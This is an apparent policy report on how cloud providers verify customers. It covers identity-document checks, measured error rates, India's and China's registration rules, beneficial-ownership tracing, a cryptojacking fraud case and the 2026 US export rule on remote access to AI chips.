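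## Asking for identity documents

A customer who pays every bill can earn a high limit without the provider learning their legal name. To learn it with any confidence, the provider needs evidence that traces back to a government, such as a passport, a driving licence or an entry in an official register.

### When Google and AWS ask for more

Google may ask customers for their legal name, address and date of birth, and for images of a government ID, a proof of address and the payment method, according to Google's *Verify your identity or payment info*. Its reasons for asking include unusual activity and legal requirements. These rules cover Google's products in general, not just Google Cloud.

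Google also has a lighter check, a temporary card charge of less than $1.95 with a six-digit code in the description. The customer has to find the charge in their bank records and type in the code. Unlike an ordinary card hold, this comes close to what NIST asks for before an organisation accepts a bank account as evidence of identity.

For Google Workspace, its email and office software for businesses, Google asks for documents if it can't verify the payment method with a code. According to *Verify your payment information*, Google accepts photo ID from either the payment method's owner or the billing administrator. An administrator's ID shows who manages the account, but not that the cardholder agreed to pay.

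AWS publishes less about its document requests outside India, so the best evidence comes from its support forum. In *Suspended AWS Account*, Subair (2026) reports that AWS suspended an account that held live client projects and asked for a government ID and proof of the payment method. The request had gone to a spam folder. After Subair sent the documents, AWS asked for them again, and the account stayed suspended for at least three days.

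In *Verification Team is disrupting my work .... again*, a customer says a couple of documents used to be enough to pass. More recently they sent an ID, a bank statement showing dozens of AWS charges, household bills in their father's name and a selfie holding the ID and a bank card. In *AWS account verification keeps getting rejected*, someone who runs a US company from abroad reports several rejections with no clear explanation. People rarely post about checks that went smoothly, so these cases may not be typical, but they show that AWS sometimes asks for documents long after signup.

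For comparison, the AI company Anthropic introduced ID checks in July 2026 for a small subset of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). When these users appeal, Anthropic may ask them for a passport or driving licence and a selfie, which an outside company, Persona, checks.

### How a document check works

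In a typical remote check, the applicant photographs a document and then takes a selfie. The provider, or a company it pays, then goes through four steps:

1. Software reads the name, date of birth and document number from the picture and compares them with what the applicant typed.
2. The checker tests whether the document is genuine. It can examine the picture for signs of forgery, ask the issuing office whether the number exists, or do both.
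3. Software compares the selfie with the photograph on the document. A separate liveness test looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera and not, for example, a printed photo or a mask.
4. The provider decides what to keep, which could be the images, the details it read from them, or only the result.

Some providers check an identity document without checking that the applicant is its holder. In India, AWS checks that the document number is valid and belongs to the name the applicant gave, but AWS's *Manage accounts in India* does not mention a selfie. In NIST's terms, this is validation without verification, so someone using a copy of another person's document could pass.

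### Measured error rates

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial systems for steps two and three in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. It set limits on how many impostors or fakes a system could accept and how many genuine users or documents it could refuse. The organisers kept the vendors anonymous, but some later identified themselves.

| What DHS tested | Systems | Met the minimum on both kinds of error | A strong result |
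|---|---|---|---|
| **Document authenticity** | 7 | 1 | 0.88% of fakes accepted, 3.15% of genuine documents refused |
| **Selfie against document photo** | 16 | At least 10 | Under 0.01% of impostors accepted, under 0.08% of genuine users refused |
| **Liveness** | 18 | At least 2 | 1.7% of attacks accepted, under 0.5% of genuine users refused |

Checking whether documents were genuine was the weakest step. The result in the table comes from Microblink, which sells document checks and says it was the only vendor to meet every minimum. That claim fits the anonymous results in Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Another system refused only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. A third refused more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. DHS used documents only from Maryland and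 California, so a cloud provider that accepts documents worldwide might see worse results.

Face matching worked better, but Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system's rate of false matches was 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's holder. Only seven of the 16 systems kept that rate to an acceptable level. Tests with similar impostors are more relevant to fraud, since an impostor is unlikely to use a document whose photo looks nothing like them.

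An honest applicant has to pass every step, so the errors at each step add up. If the errors are independent, a provider whose checks matched the three strong results in the table would pass about 96% of honest applicants on the first attempt. Typical systems pass far fewer. SAIC (2026), a contractor whose staff work on the DHS tests, reports that DHS evaluated 3,024 combinations of document, face and liveness checks, and that the median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users. That figure is too low to use as a forecast, because it includes many combinations that nobody would choose. SAIC also cites a study by another US agency in which the median of five systems accepted 85% of genuine users, with significant differences between demographic groups.

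A document checker that catches over 99% of fakes may stop less than 99% of fraudsters, because some fraudsters will have genuine documents.

### Forged and AI-generated documents

Criminals already sell AI-generated identity documents. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of forgery and detection, cites a seller who pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of them worldwide. It also cites 2024 alerts in which the FBI and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, confirmed that criminals were using AI to alter or fabricate documents such as driving licences for bank and loan fraud.

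It is less clear how good the forgeries are. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) tested several open-source models and found that their documents looked convincing at first glance but failed to reproduce the physical features of genuine ones. However, the study warns that verification systems may not inspect those features, and it cites real cases in which people passed checks with manipulated documents. Image generators have probably improved since the study came out in January.

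A general-purpose AI model may be poor at detecting fake identity documents. *IDSPACE* (2026) presents a tool that generates documents for testing identity checks. The researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-4o two generated documents and two real ones, then asked it to tell others apart. It scored about 0.52, roughly the same as guessing. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models or specialist software may do better.

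The closest evidence on faces is the DHS liveness test. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the 12 passive systems, which need no action from the user, met the minimum for catching attacks. Three of the six active systems, which ask the user to do something, met it. One of those three caught every attack but refused about 6% of genuine users. The article gives no separate results for AI-generated faces, so a provider worried about them should ask vendors for a test that includes them.

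Better image generators threaten some document checks more than others. A forger can copy how a passport looks, but can't add a person to the issuing office's records or produce the state's digital signature on a passport chip. A provider that checks those records or verifies the chip's signature therefore relies much less on software to spot fake pictures. It still needs to compare the customer's face with the passport photo to catch a thief using someone else's passport.

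### India's rule on customer records

On April 28, 2022, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud providers and VPN services to keep accurate records of their customers. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require:

- a validated name, address and contact numbers
- the dates of the service and the customer's purpose in hiring it
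- the email address, network address and time of signup, and the network addresses the customer used afterwards
- the customer's "ownership pattern"

The provider must keep all this for at least five years after the customer leaves. If a customer stays for ten years, the provider will hold their record for at least 15 years.

CERT-In explained that providers sometimes lacked the information it needed to investigate incidents. The rule is therefore mainly meant to make customers traceable, and it could do that without stopping anyone at signup. When the directions came out, the penalty for not complying was up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (a little over $1,000), or both, according to CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022). India's Jan Vishwas Act of 2023 raised the maximum fine to 10 million rupees, or roughly $110,000. The law firm Linklaters notes in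 *India new and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations* that the FAQs also extend the directions to foreign companies that serve Indian customers.

The order was due to take effect after 60 days. Providers asked for more time to build a way to validate customers, and CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) gave them until September 25, 150 days after the original order.

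CERT-In did not prescribe one method, and cloud providers have chosen different ones. AWS asks individuals for a tax card, voter card or driving licence, and businesses for a tax card or certificate of incorporation. Applicants must pass this check before using any AWS service. An organisation must also name a "key managerial person", such as a director or head of operations, but AWS describes no check on that person.

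AWS does not list Aadhaar, India's national identity number, among the documents it accepts. The applicant in *Unable to complete AWS customer verification* had only an Aadhaar card and could not proceed. E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company, offers Aadhaar as its main option for verification. According to its *Complete customer validation (KYC)*, customers enter their Aadhaar number through DigiLocker, an online document service, and then a code sent to the phone linked to their Aadhaar. They can instead send a voter card or driving licence with a selfie. Foreign customers photograph a passport or other ID and take a selfie for the payment company Stripe, which checks them while they wait.

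According to E2E Networks' *Customer validation*, an Indian organisation that provides a tax registration number can skip validation by paying any amount. A payment doesn't verify identity, so E2E presumably relies on the tax registration. E2E also asks applicants whether their company or its parent is registered in a country under US export restrictions. Those who answer "yes" must provide an export licence letter, but E2E describes no check on those who answer "no".

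The rule has also left some customers unsure whose documents to submit. An employee setting up a company account asked in *Google Cloud Billing Verification (Company Account)* whether to upload the director's ID or their own. An individual customer, goga, wrote in *Being an Indian individual, how can i setup and verify billing* that Google had asked for an organisation's registration document.

There appear to be no public figures on whether cloud abuse fell after the rule took effect. AWS and Google could probably find out from their own records by comparing the change in abuse by Indian accounts after September 2022 with the change in abuse by accounts elsewhere.

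### Real-name registration in China

China requires real-name registration, so a provider must tie an account to a verified person or company before service begins. On Alibaba Cloud's Chinese site, individuals must verify their identity before they can buy anything. Alibaba Cloud's *Individual identity verification* describes two ways to do this, both through the payment app Alipay. They can authorise Alipay to share the identity details it has already verified, or enter their name and ID number and scan their face. Children under 14 cannot register.

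Alibaba Cloud treats the verified person as the account's owner, but somebody else can pay. A customer can verify their identity with their own Alipay account and then pay from one that belongs to a relative or a company. The provider therefore knows the owner's legal name but can't assume that the owner is paying.

Companies have four options, which Alibaba Cloud compares by speed and by who has to take part. The fastest takes a few minutes and requires a face scan from the legal representative, the person who formally acts for the company. Any employee can handle another method, in which Alibaba Cloud sends a small deposit to the company's bank account. This check takes up to seven business days. The employee confirms their own identity through Alipay and uploads a photo of the business licence, which does not prove who owns the company.

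Separate Chinese companies run AWS's two regions in mainland China, Beijing and Ningxia. A company that wants an account must provide a valid Chinese business licence, according to AWS China's *FAQs*. It must also name a contact who has a mainland mobile number, and the name given must match the contact's ID card. AWS China's *Amazon Web Services China Region Account Registration Instruction* describes an automatic check of the licence. If the check fails, staff review the application and reply within two business days.

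Verified identities also make it easier to limit repeat accounts. Tencent Cloud, another Chinese provider, lets one person verify at most three accounts on its international service. A limit like this is much stronger than one on phone numbers, because a person can buy more SIM cards but would have to use someone else's legal identity to verify more accounts.

On Alibaba Cloud's international site, customers need real-name registration only for services in mainland China. According to Alibaba Cloud, they submit a passport, driving licence or company documents, and a manual review takes about three business days. Alibaba Cloud's *Who is required to complete real-name registration* recommends the Hong Kong region to customers who can't complete the process. In India, by contrast, AWS applies its extra check to customers with an Indian contact or billing address, whichever region they use.

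Alibaba Cloud and AWS China do not give a retention period for identity records in their signup instructions. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Identity verification overview*, customers cannot remove their verification without closing the account. As in India, there appear to be no public figures on whether registration reduced cloud abuse.

### Can a large provider check everyone?

The Indian and Chinese cases are good evidence that document checks for all customers are feasible at the scale of a large cloud provider, contrary to one argument against them. AWS itself checks customers in both countries, and Alibaba Cloud can verify an individual or a company within minutes.

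Providers in both countries can rely on national identity systems or a widely used payment app, and most of their customers have documents from a single country. A global system would lack these advantages, so a rule for all foreign customers, such as the one the US proposed in 2024, would be harder to follow. But checking foreign documents is possible, since Alibaba Cloud already reviews foreign passports by hand and E2E pays Stripe to check them.

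Handling failed checks would not be a serious obstacle either, because AWS, Google and Microsoft could easily afford the staff. Suppose a provider has a million honest applicants a year and an employee spends five minutes on each one who fails. If 96% pass automatically, the remaining 40,000 would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time employees. With the median DHS combination, 540,000 would fail, requiring about 25 employees.

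Losing honest customers who give up is a much bigger cost, so it is better to object that asking for documents is unprofitable than that it is impracticable. A law requiring every provider to ask would reduce that cost somewhat, because applicants who disliked the request would have fewer other providers to choose from.

Universal checks may not stop determined abusers, because someone hired to open an account can pass every step with a genuine passport and their own face. The provider would at least have the name of a real person whom investigators could question, and it could limit how many accounts that person opened.

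### Stored documents and digital credentials

The main privacy objection is that checking everyone creates large collections of identity documents, mostly from people who have done nothing wrong, and these collections do leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that an attack on one of its customer-service contractors may have exposed photos of government IDs from about 70,000 users, who had sent them to appeal decisions about their age. Customers can't change the face and date of birth on a leaked ID the way they can replace a stolen card number in a few days.

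Providers can reduce the damage by keeping less information. E2E does not store full Aadhaar numbers, and Google tells customers to black out account balances and most of the account number on bank statements. CERT-In's list for cloud providers covers validated details but does not mention copies of documents, so a provider in India could arguably delete the copies after checking them.

Digital credentials could let people prove one fact about themselves without showing a whole document. A government or another trusted issuer signs a set of facts about a person, who stores them on their phone. When a website needs one of those facts, such as the person's name or that they are over 18, the phone can send just that fact, with proof of the issuer's signature that the website can check. *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* (Liang, 2026) reports that the EU's draft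 identity-checking standards under its anti-money-laundering regulation cover credentials from eIDAS, the EU's electronic identity system, as well as documents.

A credential could in principle give a cloud provider a code unique to that customer and provider. The provider could then recognise a returning customer without learning their name, which would be enough to limit each customer to one free trial. In India, the code alone would not suffice because the provider must keep a validated name and address. A credential could still spare the provider from storing a picture of the identity document, but the name and address it kept could leak.

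## Checking a company and its owners

An identity document can establish who a person is, but many cloud customers are companies, and the person filling in the form may be a director, a junior employee or an outside contractor. To know a business customer, a provider has to establish that the company exists, that the applicant is authorized to act for it, and who owns it.

Good evidence of one of these facts may be worthless for the others. A dismissed employee can give a former employer's correct registration number, which proves that the company exists but not that the applicant has the right to act for it. The sole director of a shell company (one with no real business of its own) can prove both the company's existence and their right to act for it without naming the owner.

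### Does the company exist?

Most countries keep a register of companies. A lookup typically returns the legal name, registration number, address, date of formation and current status, and often the directors' names. This catches invented and dissolved companies, but not someone who copies a real company's details, because anyone can read the same register.

A provider should match a company's registration number and place of registration rather than rely on its name, because companies registered in different places can have the same name. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained a website certificate that displayed that name in the browser, although the well-known payment company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware. Registering the company and obtaining the certificate cost about $177. The certificate's issuer had correctly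 confirmed that Carroll's company existed.

A tax number gives similar evidence. The European Union runs a free service that confirms whether a VAT number is valid and, for some countries, returns the name and address registered to it. The three main cloud providers collect tax numbers from businesses in various countries, mainly to work out what tax to charge.

The D-U-N-S number is a nine-digit identifier that the US data company Dun & Bradstreet issues to businesses. Google requires one from organisations that publish apps in its Play store, but does not list it as a requirement for opening a Google Cloud account. Dun & Bradstreet also links each subsidiary to a parent that owns more than half of it, so the number can help to find an ultimate parent. The Legal Entity Identifier is a separate international code with a free public database, in which companies report the parent that includes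 them in its accounts. Companies can decline to report a parent for certain reasons, and many small firms have no identifier.

### Does the applicant speak for it?

A provider can test whether an applicant controls a web domain by giving them a code to add to the domain's public settings, which only an administrator of the domain can change. Sending a code to an email address at the domain is easier but weaker, because any employee with a company mailbox could receive it. With either method, the provider still has to connect the domain to the registered company, because anyone can buy a plausible domain for a few dollars.

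Someone the company has already put in charge can give better evidence of authority. The provider can compare the applicant's identity document with the directors on the register, ask a director to confirm the application, or telephone the company on a number it found independently. Alibaba Cloud has a stricter check, a face scan of the company's legal representative. In a large firm, it is impractical to involve the chief executive every time an engineer needs a test account, so most checks of authority end with a senior person delegating to a junior one. The provider then depends on the company to notice when the junior person leaves.

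### What the main clouds check, and when

AWS, Google Cloud and Azure do not publicly document any check of the three facts in their standard self-service signups, with India as the main exception.

Elsewhere, providers start checking a company when they are about to extend it credit or trust, as with Google's invoicing option. Microsoft's request form for paying Azure bills by bank transfer has asked for the company's name as it appears in a government or tax register, its website, its tax number and the year it was founded. Microsoft may then run a credit check or ask for audited accounts. These steps help Microsoft judge whether the company will pay. A thorough credit check might identify a parent company, but only because the parent could cover the debt.

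Partner and startup programmes have different checks. A firm that joins Microsoft's partner programme must show that it legally exists and that its contact works there and controls a company email address. AWS Activate, which gives startups credit, has asked for a company website and, for its larger packages, a code from an investor or accelerator. An investor has probably checked who owns the startup, so AWS benefits somewhat from that check without seeing the result.

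None of the three lists an ordinary customer's owners among its checks for invoicing or credit either. AWS does ask about the beneficial owners of certain companies that sell software through AWS Marketplace, where AWS passes money on to the seller and European payment rules apply.

| Check | Company exists | Applicant speaks for it | Who owns it | Use by the main clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Registry lookup** | Strong evidence | Only if the register names the applicant | Seldom | Partner status; registration documents in India |
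| **Tax number** | Good evidence | No | No | Collected for tax in many countries; an identity check in India |
| **D-U-N-S number** | Good evidence | No | Parent companies, where Dun & Bradstreet has traced them | Not in the signup guides |
| **Domain control** | Weak | Some evidence | No | When a company sets up staff logins under its own domain |
| **Confirmation by a director or employer** | Weak by itself | Strong evidence | No | Partner status |
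| **Credit check** | Good evidence | No | Sometimes the parent | Invoicing |
| **Ownership statement** | No | No | Depends on the honesty of whoever makes it | Some Marketplace sellers, not ordinary customers |

### Charles Parks and his companies

Charles O. Parks III, of Omaha, Nebraska, obtained about $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers in 2021 and did not pay for it, according to *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. Between January and August of that year, Parks opened numerous accounts under various names, company affiliations and email addresses. Some of the addresses belonged to MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC, which he operated.

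Parks persuaded the providers to give him higher levels of computing and to defer his bills. He deflected their questions about odd patterns of use and growing debts. He told one provider that he was building an online training company that would "serve 10,000 students simultaneously", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. Neither the company nor its students existed. Parks used the machines to mine the cryptocurrencies Ether, Litecoin and Monero.

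Prosecutors did not name the providers. DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme* reports that one lost $2.5 million and the other more than $969,000, and says they were probably AWS and Microsoft, based on the locations of their headquarters. Parks allegedly set up five accounts at one provider. He twice began using a new account within a day of the provider suspending the last one for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity", Reddick reported in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*.

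Parks was arrested on April 13, 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case*, and faced up to 20 years in prison. On August 15, 2025, Judge Eric Komitee sentenced him to a year and a day, ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, and left the amount of restitution to be decided later.

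Company checks alone would probably not have stopped Parks. He ran the two companies, so a registry lookup would presumably have found them, he could have passed a domain check, and he could truthfully have said that he spoke for them. If asked who owned them, he might well have given his real name, which would mainly have helped the provider recognise him when he came back. A provider that recorded the person behind each account could have refused the next company with the same owner, but it would also have needed a document check to catch the accounts he opened under other names.

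The providers most needed evidence about the business. Parks asked for capacity to serve 10,000 students, but he would have found it hard to produce a working website or a contract with one paying customer if they had asked for either.

A limit on Parks's unpaid balance could also have worked. He mined about $970,000 of cryptocurrency with $3.5 million of computing, or 28 cents for each dollar of computing, not far below Ho Jun Jia's 35 cents. At 28 cents, the mining would have lost Parks money if the providers had kept his unpaid balance below about 2.6 times what he had already paid. Instead, they deferred his bills, which let the balance grow.

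### Why owners are hard to find

To find a company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns it, a provider has to trace its shares, often through other companies on other countries' registers. A chain of four companies requires four successful lookups, and a single company registered in a secretive jurisdiction can stop the search.

Layers of companies can also let someone control a firm while owning only a small share of it. For example, an investor might own 51% of a holding company that owns 51% of a second company, which in turn owns 51% of the firm that rents the servers. The investor controls the firm because they can outvote everyone else at each level, but their share of its equity is only 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13%.

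That matters because ownership rules usually have a threshold. US banks have to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a business customer, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. The investor with 13% of the equity falls below that threshold, and the company could name a salaried chief executive as the person in charge. Thresholds can also miss owners who aren't trying to hide. If five friends own a firm equally, each has 20%, which is below the threshold. Lowering it to 10% would include all five, but banks could then have to check up to ten owners per company instead of four.

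A *nominee* is a shareholder or director who holds the position on somebody else's behalf. Nominees are legal in many countries and have ordinary uses, such as meeting a rule that a company must have a local director. The register accurately records the nominee's name, but the agreement that says who gives the orders is private, so a provider cannot look it up.

Public records of owners are patchy too. Many US states do not ask for the owners' names when someone forms a company, so their registers do not list them. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened ownership registers to the public, because it interfered too much with privacy, and several member states closed theirs. Britain's register is open, but for years the registrar published what companies filed without verifying it. Since November 2025, Britain has been phasing in identity checks for directors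 and people with significant control. The checks should keep invented people off the register, but a real person standing in for the true owner can still pass them.

#### The Global Shell Games experiment

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman measured how easily a stranger could get a company without revealing its real owner. For *Global Shell Games*, published as a report in 2012 and expanded into a book in 2014, they posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards call for such firms to identify the real owner, normally from certified documents.

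Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. These percentages exclude firms that ignored the email, some of which may have been turning the customer away. Some firms that replied might also have asked for more before completing a sale.

The researchers varied the emails at random to see what made a difference:

- Firms were less likely to reply to a customer whose profile suggested a link to terrorism, and less likely to offer that customer an anonymous company.
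- Customers whose profile suggested corruption also got fewer replies, but the firms that did reply were less likely to demand certified documents from them.
- Reminding firms of the international rules made them no more likely to follow them, even when the email mentioned penalties.
- Offering to pay extra for confidentiality reduced demands for certified documents.

Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the US and Britain. This evidence suggests that a cloud provider in a rich country has more reason to suspect domestic companies than Caribbean ones.

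A customer can also keep asking until a firm agrees, so the average rate of compliance matters less than it seems. If each reply has a 22% chance of coming from a firm that asks for nothing, the chance of at least one such reply among ten is about 92%. The resulting company is genuine. It has a registration number and can get a tax number, and a provider that looks it up will find it in good standing.

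The emails are now about 15 years old, and many countries have tightened their rules since, so the experiment is poor evidence of today's rates. But a cloud provider faces the same problem wherever any firm still sells companies without asking who will own them.

### What US law requires companies to disclose

Congress tried to close this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021 and required most small US companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the US. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still had to report, and they did not have to name owners who were US persons. Carahsoft's *FinCEN's New BOI Rule* (2026) refers to a newer rule, so the details may have changed since, and a designer should check the current rule.

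The exemption made little direct difference to cloud providers, which never had access to the database. FinCEN had limited access mainly to government authorities and, with the customer's consent, banks. The exemption affects providers indirectly, because an investigator who traces an abusive account to a US company can no longer count on finding a federal record of the company's owners.

Banks still have to ask. FinCEN's Customer Due Diligence Rule, dating from 2016, requires them to identify and verify the beneficial owners of most business customers. On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed three changes, which WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) sets out:

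- Banks would not have to collect the same ownership information each time an existing customer opens another account. FinCEN already allows this by a temporary order and would make it permanent.
- Banks could ask for information about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it.
- Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number for a beneficial owner.

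Comments are due by January 19, 2027. WilmerHale welcomes the change on repeat collection because asking again causes a lot of friction and yields little information. That seems right for a customer that opens three accounts in a month. But a company's owners can change over several years, and new accounts at least gave the bank a regular chance to find out. The other two changes concern who the named owners are, and would not help a bank find an owner the company has failed to name.

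The bank rule also generally lets a bank rely on what a company says about who its owners are, unless the bank has reason to doubt it. The bank must verify the identity of the people named, but if the company names a nominee with a genuine passport, the bank may do everything the rule requires and still have the wrong person on file. Bank-style ownership checks for cloud accounts, which the US government proposed in its 2024 draft rule, would have the same weakness.

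### An export rule that depends on the customer's parent

Since November 19, 2026, a US export rule has given some data-centre operators a legal reason to find out who owns or controls a customer. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports.

BIS already applied an ownership test to chip sales. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo. It has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).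 The test applies wherever the buyer is located, so an exporter needs a licence to sell these chips to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, just as it would to sell them to the parent.

Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside its export regulations. A company that could not buy a chip could therefore often rent one in a third country over the internet. BIS (2026) describes the new rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

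#### The threshold in chips

The new control is section 744.24 of the export regulations. It requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to re-export or transfer them abroad, if the party doing so has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. The data centre can be anywhere outside the US. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP).

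TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold therefore comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. With Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of around 36,000, it takes only about 330 chips.

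At an illustrative $2.50 per chip per hour, 760 H100s would cost about $1.4 million a month. Even Parks used only about $440,000 of computing a month on average, across two providers. A customer near the threshold will almost certainly have dealt with a salesperson.

Smaller customers might still matter if their use is counted together. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to computing for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, so it is unclear whether an operator has to combine the use of unrelated customers. If so, 100 customers with one eight-chip server each would exceed the threshold, and the operator would need to know the parent of every one. Splitting the hardware between buildings does not avoid the threshold, which also applies across "linked" data centres that share work and data as a single system. Morrison Foerster suggests that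 operators with several sites consider keeping the computing for D:5 and Macau customers separate.

#### Who has to check

Before shipping chips to an overseas data centre, the exporter has to consider who will use them. After that, the duty falls on the people running the data centre. If an operator begins to supply a covered customer above the threshold a year after buying its chips, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale.

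BIS requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including whether persons in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control them. Operators that were already supplying significant computing to covered customers have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case.

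Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, are exempt. To use the exemption, an operator has to know what the customer is doing with the chips. Providers mostly cannot see this, so they will probably have to rely on the customer's description, much as two of them did with Parks.

#### What counts as knowledge

An operator cannot avoid the rule by declining to ask questions. The export regulations define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, as quoted by NYU Compliance & Enforcement. Regulators can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided learning them. In 2004, BIS proposed a broader definition based on what a "reasonable person" would have known, but the high-probability wording remains.

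For example, an operator would be in trouble if its staff noticed that a customer's invoices went to an office in Shenzhen and chose not to investigate. It would be in a much better position if it had asked for the customer's ownership structure and checked it against the available registers, but was deceived by a convincing forgery. Morrison Foerster notes that the test concerns knowledge at the time of the transaction. The control also covers later changes of use, so an operator that learns partway through a contract that a customer has a new Chinese parent would be unwise to wait until renewal to act.

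#### A parent is not quite an owner

The licence requirement depends on a company's headquarters and its ultimate parent, which are usually easier to find than a beneficial owner. A parent that consolidates its subsidiaries' accounts often lists them in its annual report, but an individual owner doesn't publish such a report.

If a person living in China directly owns a company headquartered in Malaysia, that company has no parent company. Read literally, the parent-company test might not cover it, even though the required due diligence should identify the owner. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) had already advised chip exporters to analyse ultimate beneficial ownership across their customers. That is more than they need to identify a parent company, but it is sensible because an owner's other businesses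 may reveal a parent that the customer did not mention.

Other export rules are moving in the same direction. A Federal Register rule of January 2026 on selling certain chips to China requires, as one condition, that the recipient use rigorous KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Another rule would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to affiliates in which they hold at least half the shares. It is on hold until January 10, 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). If it takes effect, exporters will have to add up shareholdings as well as identify the ultimate parent company.

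### Is ownership information easy to get from large customers?

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that cloud providers should identify customers who rent very large amounts of AI computing. They thought ownership information would be easy to get from these customers.

Investigating a large customer's owners costs little compared with the contract. A customer renting 760 H100s for a year at $2.50 an hour each pays about $16.6 million, so a $10,000 investigation would add 0.06% to the bill. These customers negotiate contracts and have lawyers, and their banks have probably already asked for the same information. They are also unlikely to abandon a purchase worth millions over a form, particularly if rival providers have to ask for the same thing, so the usual objection that extra checks drive away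 honest applicants is weak here.

For most large customers, the claim is probably correct. A listed company can point to its annual report, and a startup can send the shareholder table it prepared for investors. Even a complicated private group can usually produce a chart of its structure within days. There appear to be no published figures on how many cloud customers refuse or fail to answer, but a refusal by a customer this large would itself be a good reason to withhold the chips.

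The claim is much weaker for a customer that wants to hide its parent, because such a customer will also supply a chart promptly, but with a nominee at the top. Spending more helps, because investigators can interview directors, trace where the money came from and compare the shareholders with those of other companies. They may still fail if the only evidence is a private agreement. Egan and Heim are right that providers can easily obtain an answer, but that answer may be false, and the export rule matters most for customers with a reason to lie.

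A hidden parent company can also avoid looking large by splitting its use across subsidiaries. Ten subsidiaries with 80 H100s each would together use 800 chips, enough to cross the threshold, while each pays only about $146,000 a month. A provider that asks only its biggest customers about ownership would not ask any of them. To find them, it would have to look for links between mid-sized accounts, as fraud teams do to find repeat customers. Resellers are even harder to check. The rule covers indirect access, but a provider may know who owns a reseller without knowing who the reseller's customers are.

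A provider could at least measure how often customers make false statements about who owns them. Each year it could pay an outside firm to investigate in depth who owns a small random sample of its large and medium-sized customers, then compare the findings with what those customers had said. The investigators would miss some of the best-hidden owners, so the true share of false statements would be at least as high as the share they found.

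## Why the checks target fraud and not national-security risk

Apart from the export rule of November 2026, which covers only very large users of AI chips, almost every check described so far protects the provider against customers who won't pay. But a hacker working for a foreign government can pay, and may need only one small server.

Such hackers have good reasons to rent servers in the United States. Kelly and Saade explain that traffic relayed through a US server looks domestic, which hides its origin. Hackers can also open an account, use it and abandon it before US agencies have time to investigate.

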